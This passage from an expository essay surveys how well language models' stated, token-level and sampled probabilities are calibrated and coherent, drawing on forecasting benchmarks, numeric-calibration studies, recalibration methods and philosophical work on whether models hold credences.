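| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

If a model overstates its confidence by the same amount throughout, its average confidence equals the sum in the last column. The sums all lie between 80 and 96, while accuracy ranges from 4% to 46%. So the better models may have lower errors mostly because they answer more questions correctly, not because they state lower confidence.

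Some of the measured calibration error comes from mistakes in the test, because a model that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the full set then rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points, which is still very large. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45 points.

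*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on real and on artificial pictures. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had an average confidence of 87.5% but a balanced accuracy of 58.3%. Among the leading models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by only 0.1 percentage points. But stated confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. It was at most 7.8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in June, and at most 12.4 points higher in July.

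GPT-5.6 Sol was also close to calibrated on average in Sánchez's chart-reading test. But it stated a probability of 90–100% for almost all its answers, so the probabilities could hardly help a user decide which answers to check. Fable 5 was less well calibrated on average, though its probabilities were more spread out.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an extreme case from mathematical research. A frontier model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%.

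| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 from saying 10%. But the AUROC was 0.71, and the share solved rose with the stated chance in every group except the last, which held a single conjecture. A mathematician could use the model's stated chances to decide which conjecture to give it first, but not to estimate how many it will solve. The ranking is also uncertain because there were only nine successes.

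### Whether the figures fit together

Because coherence tests don't need the right answers, they also work for events that haven't happened yet. For any two events A and B, the rules of probability require

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0,

because adding P(A) and P(B) counts the cases where both happen twice. Suppose A is rain and B is cold weather on a random day in England. The middle column of the table gives a coherent set of probabilities. The last column belongs to a forecaster whose figures all lean towards 50%, by the rule 0.8 times the true value plus 0.1.

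| Event | Coherent probability | Leaning figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Cold | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rain and cold | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Rain but not cold | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Cold but not rain | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Rain or cold, or both | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The chance of rain plus the chance of cold, minus the chance of both and the chance of either, should equal zero. The coherent figures satisfy this identity, since 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.55 = 0. The leaning figures also satisfy it, since 0.42 + 0.34 − 0.22 − 0.54 = 0, although every one of them is wrong. Each is 0.8 times the coherent figure plus 0.1, and the extra 0.1s cancel because the identity adds two figures and subtracts two. Other identities expose the bias. The chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain should equal the chance of either, but the leaning figures give 0.42 + 0.22 − 0.54 = 0.10. The chances of rain alone, cold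 alone and both should also add up to the chance of either, but here the excess is 0.30 + 0.22 + 0.22 − 0.54 = 0.20, because three figures are added and only one is subtracted.

In 2024 Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on eight such identities. They used 12 pairs of weather events and 12 pairs of political and economic events, and asked for each probability in a separate query as a number between 0 and 1. The models showed the same pattern as people in earlier experiments. Identities with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero, while those with more added terms came out above zero, by an amount that grew with the surplus. Larger models and lower temperatures gave smaller deviations, but no model was fully coherent.

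To explain the human pattern, psychologists have proposed that people estimate a probability from a few noisy samples. In the Bayesian Sampler model, a person calls to mind N cases, counts the x cases in which the event occurs, and combines the count with a prior belief that favours the middle of the scale. The resulting judgement is (x + β)/(N + 2β), where β is the strength of the prior. If the underlying probability is θ, the average judgement is

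Nθ/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is the leaning forecaster's 0.8θ + 0.1. With no samples, every judgement would be 0.5, and the two unbalanced identities above would equal 0.5 and 1. Real judgements give values between these and the coherent ones, which suggests that they contain some information about the events.

Zhu and Griffiths propose that language models do something similar because they predict the next token. Under certain assumptions, a prediction of the next item in a sequence is an average over possible hidden causes, each weighted by how plausible it is given the text. If the hidden cause is the event's probability, the figure the model writes is an estimate that includes a prior, which pulls it towards the middle.

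The evidence for this mechanism is thin, and much weaker than the experiment's evidence for the incoherence itself. The derivation treats the most likely numeral as the average, and it assumes that the order of the items doesn't matter, which Zhu and Griffiths admit may not hold for tokens. A rival theory of human judgement predicts the same averages without any prior. If a person has a 10% chance of misreading each sample, the average judgement is 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), which is again 0.8θ + 0.1. Imitation could also produce the pattern, since the models learned from text by people whose judgements have this bias.

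The bias matters most when someone calculates with the figures. To find the chance of rain on a cold day, a user divides the chance that a day is both rainy and cold by the chance that it is cold. The coherent figures give 0.15/0.30 = 50%, and the leaning ones give 0.22/0.34 = 65%. The error can grow with the number of figures. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of winning a contract that only one can win, the leaning forecaster gives each of them 18%, which adds up to 180% instead of 100%.

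### The cost of contradicting yourself

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures incoherence in money. It treats a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and asks how much a trader could be certain to win by exploiting the contradictions between them, whatever happens. If the model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

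−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

The trader's profit is zero when a + b = 1. For the 70% and 45% in the first section's Sugeno example, it is 0.024. The paper counts a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

| Event | Negation | Total | Guaranteed profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 115% | 0.024 | Fails |
| 50% | 55% | 105% | 0.003 | Passes |
| 98% | 7% | 105% | 0.016 | Fails |

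An excess of five percentage points counts as a larger error near 0% or 100% than near the middle of the scale. This is sensible, because a 2% risk and a 7% risk call for different precautions, while 45% and 50% seldom do. But a biased forecaster can still pass this check every time if its probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 1. A model's probabilities therefore need several kinds of check before they can count as coherent.

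Zhu and Griffiths note that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the outcome. For example, changing 70% and 45% to 62.5% and 37.5% lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.011, whether or not Sugeno won the award.

The models that Zhu and Griffiths tested date from 2023, and recent ones are probably more coherent, since coherence tends to improve with model size. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, observes that models now understand that probabilities must add up to 100%. It also reports that AI forecasting systems still sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident in their reasoning.

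AI systems seem to be particularly weak at conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won the next election. These are the probabilities that matter most when choosing between policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts quoted in the article expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

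### Asking again and asking differently

Stated probabilities contain noise if they change while the evidence stays the same. Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's answers do. The sampling model predicts this pattern and gives the variance as Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)². For the leaning forecaster, the standard deviation would be 0.14 when the true probability is 0.40 and 0.06 when it is 0.05.

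This noise makes the expected Brier score of a single answer worse than the score of the average answer by exactly the variance of the answers. For the event with probability 0.40, the noise would add 0.019 to the score. Setting the temperature to zero hides the variation but doesn't correct it, because the user still gets one figure out of a range.

Repeated runs look steadier in the ConfidenceBench results, where models' Brier scores had standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.021 over three runs. But each score is an average over 200 questions, and the figures for individual questions can change considerably even when the average barely changes.

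Asking for numbers instead of verbal classes seems to affect the level of the figures more than their order, at least in Kumaran and colleagues' test of Gemma on trivia. Wording has larger effects. Ulmer and colleagues found that social roles have an influence, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which prompt design substantially affected calibration across models. A calibration error therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and users who word the request differently can't assume it still holds.

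Psychologists call it anchoring when people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. A large experiment on numbers in the prompt comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing competition in which the Forecasting Research Institute has AI systems predict real events. Half the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on an event and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The institute runs its own baseline models on the same market questions twice, once with a recent market price in the prompt and once without.

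*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis posted on a forum with its code, compares 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. Adding the price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs. Scores use ForecastBench's Brier Index, 100(1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Always saying 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
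|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the market price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the market price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Including the market price in the prompt improved the models' forecasts by about 16 points. Repeating the price would have improved them further, so the models' own adjustments made the forecasts worse on average. A market price is good evidence, and a sensible forecaster should move towards it, so this isn't anchoring in the psychologists' sense. To measure the irrational part, someone would have to show the models the price of an unrelated question. Still, the result means that an estimate a model gives after seeing someone else's is not an independent second opinion.

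When a model isn't shown the market price, a low score near 50 on the index doesn't prove that its estimates contain no information. Half of all market prices in ForecastBench lie within five points of 0% or 100%, so a model that has no news and usually gives moderate figures scores very badly on questions that are almost settled.

### Forecasts of events after training

Forecasting questions test whether a model is only imitating its training text better than trivia questions do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer, so the answers can't be in the training text. A model that keeps forecasting well must be using information about the events.

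In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. Tests of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and depend less on looking up data.

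A high p-value shows only that the data can't distinguish two forecasters, which may still differ in accuracy. The human forecasts are also old and few. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters made them on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have an outcome so far. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to comparing machines that keep improving with this fixed set of human forecasts. The institute acknowledged the problem in its post and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

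Dominus found that the published human score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although the forecasts hadn't changed. The pool of questions had become harder, and ForecastBench rescales every score accordingly, so scores from different dates can't be validly compared.

Dominus also tested whether any forecasters improved on the market price they were shown, to measure what they added themselves. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each did significantly better than the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Dominus considers these separate tests fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. Some other systems may simply follow the market. In one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within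 half a point of a market price, though a forecaster can also arrive at the price independently.

Competitions without the old human record give similar results. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the AI team's scores since 2024.

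| Season | AI team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every single AI system in the summer.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One developer, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and the cup covers only about four months, so the result is little evidence of how well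 AI systems predict events years ahead.

### Bare models and forecasting systems

Few of these successes came from a language model that was just given a question and asked for a figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final figure. The winner of the spring 2026 tournament for AI systems on Metaculus also combined several research tools, ran its forecasts repeatedly and aggregated the results.

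Metaculus ran 65 simpler entries in that tournament to compare the underlying models. They all used the same prompt, with instructions to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the event could turn out either way, before giving a probability from 0 to 100. The best entries also got a summary of recent news. The top one used GPT-5.1 and was the only one of the 65 to reach the top 20 of 173, though it finished outside the top ten. A similar entry using OpenAI's o1 had won the early 2025 tournament.

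The components that developers add to a language model seem to matter more than they used to. However, Metaculus does not attribute the winning system's success to any particular part of it, and the developers who build such systems may be better at choosing models and prompts. According to Astral Codex Ten, bare models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

Combining forecasts helps up to a point. In the spring tournament, the best AI system on its own scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten systems scored around −2. In the summer, the median of all 274 systems scored −12.1. When a product reports the median of ten forecasts, its accuracy is that of the combined forecast, and a single one of the ten would usually be less accurate.

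These systems can also answer questions that nobody has tested them on. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, the system answered 7%, citing reasons including the large number of viruses and the failure of 50 years of vaccine research. These reasons make the figure more credible, but good results over a few months can't establish that such a system's forecasts are calibrated over 14 years.

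### Ranges for unknown quantities

An estimate of a quantity is more useful with a range, and ranges can be checked for calibration too. If a model gives a 90% interval for the cost of each of 100 bridges, about 90 of the intervals should contain the actual cost. If only 60 do, the intervals are too narrow.

Coverage alone, like calibration error, is easy to manipulate. A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage with nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one, none of them useful. A proper score therefore also penalizes width. For a 90% interval from l to u, the usual interval score is the width, u − l, plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster estimates that a bridge will cost 80 to 120 million dollars. If it costs 100 million, the score is 40. If it costs 125 million, the score is 40 + 20 × 5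 = 140. Forecasters get the best expected score by setting the interval so that they see a 5% chance of the true value falling below it and a 5% chance of it falling above.

The Metaculus tournaments test something close to this. On numeric questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, forecasters submit a whole probability distribution, and their score depends on how much probability they placed near the true value. In spring 2026 the AI team beat the professionals on these questions by 3.5 points, after losing by 23.2 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus warns against relying on this result, since there were only 21 such questions. Ordinary software may also have done much to shape the distributions. The winning system built its curves from percentiles, and the best open-source entry smoothed its curves.

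This score rewards both accuracy and interval widths that match the real uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the 90% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes. With 21 questions, a direct count would hardly help, because intervals that contain the truth only 80% of the time would still cover at least 19 of the 21 outcomes in about 18% of such tests. ForecastBench has hundreds of questions in each round, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions in autumn 2026 about quantiles, the points that mark the ends of such intervals.

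## Which number to read, and how to correct it

A user can get a probability from a language model by asking for a percentage, looking up the token probabilities, or repeating the question and counting the answers. These numbers can be far from the truth even when simple arithmetic gives the right probability. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models a sentence in which Tommy blindly takes a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The sentence stops just before the colour. The probability that the next word is "red" should be 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o put it at 99.7%.

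The team built three datasets of such problems. The first has 165,000 sentences about pairs of colours, with numbers up to 999. The second has 33,600 short stories, such as one in which lightning strikes a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The third has 4,500 problems in which someone draws a whole number from a short interval, with every number equally likely. The team tested eight open models, each in a base and a chat version, and four OpenAI models. They told the chat models to match their output to the numbers in the text.

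The table compares some chat models with simple rules by the distance between their probabilities and the correct ones. For a problem with two options, a distance of 0.40 means each option's probability is off by about 28 percentage points, provided the model gives almost no probability to other words.

| Rule or model | Colours | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the more numerous option | 0.15 | 0.17 |
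| Random split | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100% on the more numerous option | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.55 | 0.57 |

None of the 12 chat models did better than a random split on either dataset. On the stories, the OpenAI models also assigned a substantial part of their probability to words other than the two options, which increases their distances.

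The order of the colours often mattered more than the numbers. When the sentence listed purple before white, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 test cases, although white was more numerous in half of them. When white came first, it favoured the more numerous colour in 99 of 100 cases. Llama 3.1 8B tended to favour whichever colour came second.

Calibration was also related to how common the numbers are in ordinary text. When one number in a colour problem was much more common than the other, base models were worse calibrated (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71) and the OpenAI chat models were better calibrated (−0.40 to −0.61). Frequency may not be the cause. Small numbers are usually more common than large ones, so a pair with very different frequencies tends to have a lopsided correct answer, which helps a model that always favours the larger number.

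*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), an update from the researchers' company, Kensho, tested newer models on 10,000 new examples each. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour. GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the first colour. None of the newer models was closer to the correct probabilities than GPT-4o.

### Three things a token probability can describe

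In the position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that such results need not be failures. A token probability may describe how texts continue, which answer is best to give, or how often an event occurs.

| What the probability describes | Correct value for "red" |
|---|---|
| How texts continue | The share of writers who put "red" here |
| Which answer is best to give | 100% |
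| How often the event occurs | 70% |

The second value is 100% because someone who wants to guess right as often as possible should always say "red". That is right 70% of the time, while saying "red" in 70% of cases and "blue" in 30% is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. With 99 red and 98 blue marbles, the advantage is tiny, but "red" is still the better guess every time. Post-training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the token probability of the best guess towards 1. On this view, GPT-5.2 gives the best answer, and its token probability is not an estimate of the chance of drawing red.

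How texts continue is a poor guide to events for a different reason. Word probabilities match event probabilities only if the writers saw what happened and reported it faithfully. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Writers can also be wrong. In a survey that the paper cites, 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat, but a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give that claim a 10% chance.

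Wagner and Abend conclude that users should ask the model to write the probability in its answer, which they call second-order prediction. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and wants to answer accurately will then write 70%. This removes the conflict between guessing well and reporting the chance, because the chance is now the answer requested. The abstract in the ICML conference programme calls this the "only theoretically sound method". The full paper is more cautious and makes an exception for a separate estimator trained for this purpose.

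The paper acknowledges that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated. It argues that these errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which better training can fill. By contrast, a token probability near 1 for the best guess is the intended result of training, so correcting it would require different data or a different loss.

### The case for matching the context

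Lovering and colleagues assume the opposite, that when a text implies a probability, the model's next-word probabilities should match it. Their reason is practical. Suppose a city has hundreds of equally good restaurants and a model always recommends the same one, perhaps because of something as irrelevant as its name. No single user gets bad advice, but all the other restaurants lose customers.

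Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, take the same position on games of chance. They argue that a model asked to flip a fair coin is trustworthy only if it is equally likely to answer heads or tails. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model ten such tasks and ran each prompt five times. Both models answered "heads" and rolled a 4 every time. Adding the word "fair" lowered GPT-4.1's probability for "heads" only from about 1.000 to 0.999. When the prompt asked for a playing card chosen uniformly at random, DeepSeek's average probability for the card it named rose from 0.60 to 0.99, although the correct value is 0.02.

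The token figures for DeepSeek may be unreliable. On the plain die prompt, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.30, yet it answered 4 in all five runs. If the chance of a 4 were 0.30, that would happen in about one of every 400 sets of five runs.

Wagner and Abend can answer that a user who needs a random choice should ask for the probabilities, and a program could then make the draw. But that doesn't justify all the marble results. The sentence reports a colour that Tommy has already drawn, and the researchers had told the chat models to follow the numbers, so always naming the likelier colour was no longer the best response. Aiming for accuracy also can't explain why GPT-4.1 mini favours the first colour in the list.

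Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered trivia questions directly. This result helps both sides. It means that probabilities over texts can serve as probabilities of being correct, so a general rule against using them is hard to defend. The questions were in the usual quiz format, so asking for an answer does not by itself push a model's probability onto one guess.

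Wagner and Abend's framework can accommodate this. People who write down the answers to trivia questions usually know them, so the text is mostly a faithful report. The framework also predicts that rewarding single replies in post-training will concentrate the probabilities and worsen calibration. Lovering and colleagues saw the same concentration on their third dataset, where the correct distributions had an average entropy of 2.27 bits. The open models' base versions averaged about 2.44 bits, and their chat versions only about 1.25. This shows that the extreme certainty came with the chat training, though not that the base versions put the probability on the right numbers.

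Whether the probabilities of a model's answers measure its confidence therefore depends on how the model was trained. They are a reasonable measure for a base model that answers directly, but for a chat model they largely reflect which replies its training favored.

### What each number measures and costs

| Number | What it measures | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | The figure the model writes when someone asks for one | A few extra tokens | Often too high, clusters on a few values, depends on the wording of the request |
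| Token probability | The chance of one particular wording, given the text before it | None, if the provider shows it | Splits between different wordings, nears 1 after reasoning or preference training, often unavailable |
| Sampled frequency | How often the model gives the same answer | One full run per sample | Treats a repeated error as certainty, depends on the temperature |

Sampled frequency is also imprecise unless the number of runs is large. If the true share is 81%, the standard error for n runs is √(0.81 × 0.19/n), or about 12 percentage points for 10 runs and 4 for 100. More runs don't correct a mistake the model keeps repeating. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) notes that the most probable answer typically dominates when a model answers repeatedly, and proposes checking whether the answer stays the same across different contexts.

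The Amazon study *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* compared the three numbers. Qwen3-32B classified texts from four datasets, for example by sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The cost in the table is relative to having the model give only the category. Sampling used four runs.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
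|---|---|---|---|
| Random figure | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated probability | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated probability, two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Sampled frequency | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Average of four stated probabilities | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Stated probability, averaged over digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

Sampled frequency cost more than twice as much as a stated probability and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Four runs may be too few, because they allow only a handful of different values. Asking for two guesses with a probability for each, a variant of the method that Tian and colleagues had tested on early chat models, gave the best result. All the differences are modest and come from one model. The random figures, which carry no information, had a lower calibration error than every method except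 the two guesses.

The Amazon researchers also found that the ranking of methods can depend on how the accuracy-rejection curve is drawn. If a user accepts only answers above some level of confidence and passes the rest to a person, this curve shows the accuracy of the accepted answers at each rejection rate. The area under it averages that accuracy over all rejection rates. With straight lines between the points, sampled frequency scored 0.808, the highest of five methods. But a method with few distinct values offers few thresholds, and a user can't choose a point between two of them. When the researchers drew the curve in steps, which reflects the actual choices, sampled frequency scored 0.683, the lowest of the five.

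For a chat model, the stated probability is usually the number to start from. It takes little compute, works with closed models, and did at least as well as the alternatives in this comparison. Repeated runs are still worth doing when a decision matters, because conflicting answers are a warning you would not get from a single confident figure.

### Averaging over the numerals

A stated probability is one draw from the model's distribution over numerals, and the average of that distribution uses more of the available information. Suppose the output layer gives probability 0.2 to "60", 0.5 to "70", 0.2 to "80" and 0.1 to "90". The average is

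0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 90 = 72.

A user who reads the mean of the distribution, 72%, gets the same figure every time, while a user who reads the model's written answer gets 90% in one run out of ten. The variance of the distribution is 0.0076 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with repeated runs, averaging lowers the expected Brier score by exactly this amount compared with using a single written answer.

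This is easy in a model with one token for every whole percentage. Qwen writes one digit per token, so the Amazon study averages the tens digit and the units digit separately and adds the results:

Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d), with d from 0 to 9.

The second sum is an approximation, because the program only returns probabilities for the units digit that follows the tens digit the model wrote. Suppose the model gives equal chances to 95 and 80. The true average is 87.5, and the tens digits contribute 85. The formula then adds 5 if the model wrote a 9, giving 90, or 0 if it wrote an 8, giving 85. The researchers consider this acceptable because the tens digit matters most. The formula also needs a special rule for 100, which has three digits.

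The benefit of averaging was a finer scale. On the film reviews, Qwen stated only eight different probabilities, and it stated exactly 95% more than half the time. Averaging produced 630 different values. With the stated probabilities, a user who wanted an accuracy of at least 98% had to reject 39.7% of the answers, because the next lower threshold rejected 23.6% and gave an accuracy of 97.9%. With the averaged values, rejecting 28.1% was enough.

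Averaging changed little else. Over the four datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670 and the calibration error fell from 0.235 to 0.234. This is expected when the whole distribution is too high. If the model puts nearly all its probability on figures between 85 and 98, the average also lies in that range, even if only 65% of the answers are right. Averaging removes sampling noise, but correcting the overall level requires a record of which answers were right.

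### Recalibration from a record of outcomes

Suppose someone has checked 200 answers for which a model stated 90%, and 140 were right. The observed share is 140/200 = 70%, so the user should read this model's "90%" as 70%. The standard error of the share is

√(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032,

and about twice that gives a 95% margin of 6 percentage points. The true share is probably between 64% and 76%. With only 20 checked answers the margin would be 20 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,000.

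The correction lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, a reduction equal to the square of the 20-point error. A user can correct every figure the model states with a table, which needs eight rows if the model uses eight figures. Averaged numerals take too many values for a table, so the user has to group them or fit a smooth curve. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, such a curve lowered the calibration error more than changing the model's activations did.

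This kind of table can't distinguish between answers that have the same number. Suppose 100 of the 200 answers named capital cities and 95 of those were right, while the other 100 named prize winners and 45 of those were right.

| Answers stated at 90% | Checked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Prize winners | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Together | 200 | 140 | 70% |

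The user reads 70% in both cases, which is too low for the capitals and much too high for the prize winners, even though the corrected figures are perfectly calibrated across all 200 answers. Reading 95% for the capitals and 45% for the prize winners would lower the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15. Because the stated "90%" is the same for both groups, the user would need something else to tell them apart, such as the topic of the question, the token probabilities or disagreement between repeated runs.

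Recalibration fails when the questions change, as the same example shows. If the next batch of questions on which the model states 90% contains nine about prize winners for every one about a capital city, the share of right answers will be 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 95% = 50%, but the table will still give 70%. The model hasn't changed, and the record was correct for the old mixture of questions. A new version of the model or a new prompt can also make the table wrong. The margin of 6 points doesn't cover any of these errors, since it measures only random sampling variation within the old mixture.

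Users can limit the error by keeping separate records for different kinds of question and regularly checking a few recent answers. Checking forecasts is slow because the outcomes are known only months later. For one-off questions about the distant future, there may never be a suitable record.

### Degree of belief or useful signal

If a model writes "90%" and the user reads it as 70%, it is unclear whether either number is the model's credence, or degree of belief. Researchers often treat the available numbers as measures of credence. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses token probabilities, agreement between runs and stated confidence as proxies for what a model believes.

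Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They also argue that it is plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because the model samples the figure at random, so the same credence could lead to 70% in one run and 90% in the next. Repeating the question reveals the whole distribution, but that distribution depends on the temperature and on whether the program leaves out unlikely tokens. The user chooses both settings, whereas a credence ought to be a property of the model itself. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and leaving no tokens out, but they still see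 no established reason why the resulting frequencies should equal a credence.

We need a rule that connects words to propositions to get a credence from token probabilities. Suppose a model is asked whether Sugeno won the award, and its output layer gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to equivalents such as "sure", 0.20 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to unrelated words. Keeling and Street examine three rules, which give different credences in this example.

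| Rule | Credence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | Ignores other ways of agreeing |
| Sum of all words that agree | 0.60 | Credences for yes and no add up to less than 1 |
| That sum, divided by the total for yes and no | 0.75 | Leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude |

Nobody knows how to combine a 12% chance of writing "probably" with a 50% chance of writing "Yes". Rewording the question would also change all the numbers.

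In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. They propose an account of credence that assigns strength of belief from next-token probabilities alone. They doubt that every model has beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false, while a base model's internal states, even if false, are defective only if they predict text badly. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for these states, and they can then become beliefs.

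This account fits poorly with the evidence on calibration. The models whose token probabilities best match their accuracy are base models, which, on this view, may have no beliefs. Chat models are better candidates for having beliefs, but training has moved their token probabilities towards whatever reply earned the highest reward. If those probabilities are credences, GPT-4o was almost certain that Tommy drew a red marble. It seems more natural to say that they measure something other than credence.

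Other philosophers ask for more than one kind of evidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy (it is right often enough), coherence (it fits with the model's other beliefs), uniformity (it works the same way across topics) and use (it affects what the model does). Stated probabilities are only partly accurate, and they often fail on coherence and uniformity. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites further evidence that models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability. Evidence for use has grown since Keeling and Street wrote. Steering experiments by Kumaran and colleagues indicate that a model's internal evaluation of its answer affects the confidence it states, though that evaluation may be closer to a commitment to the answer than to a credence in its truth.

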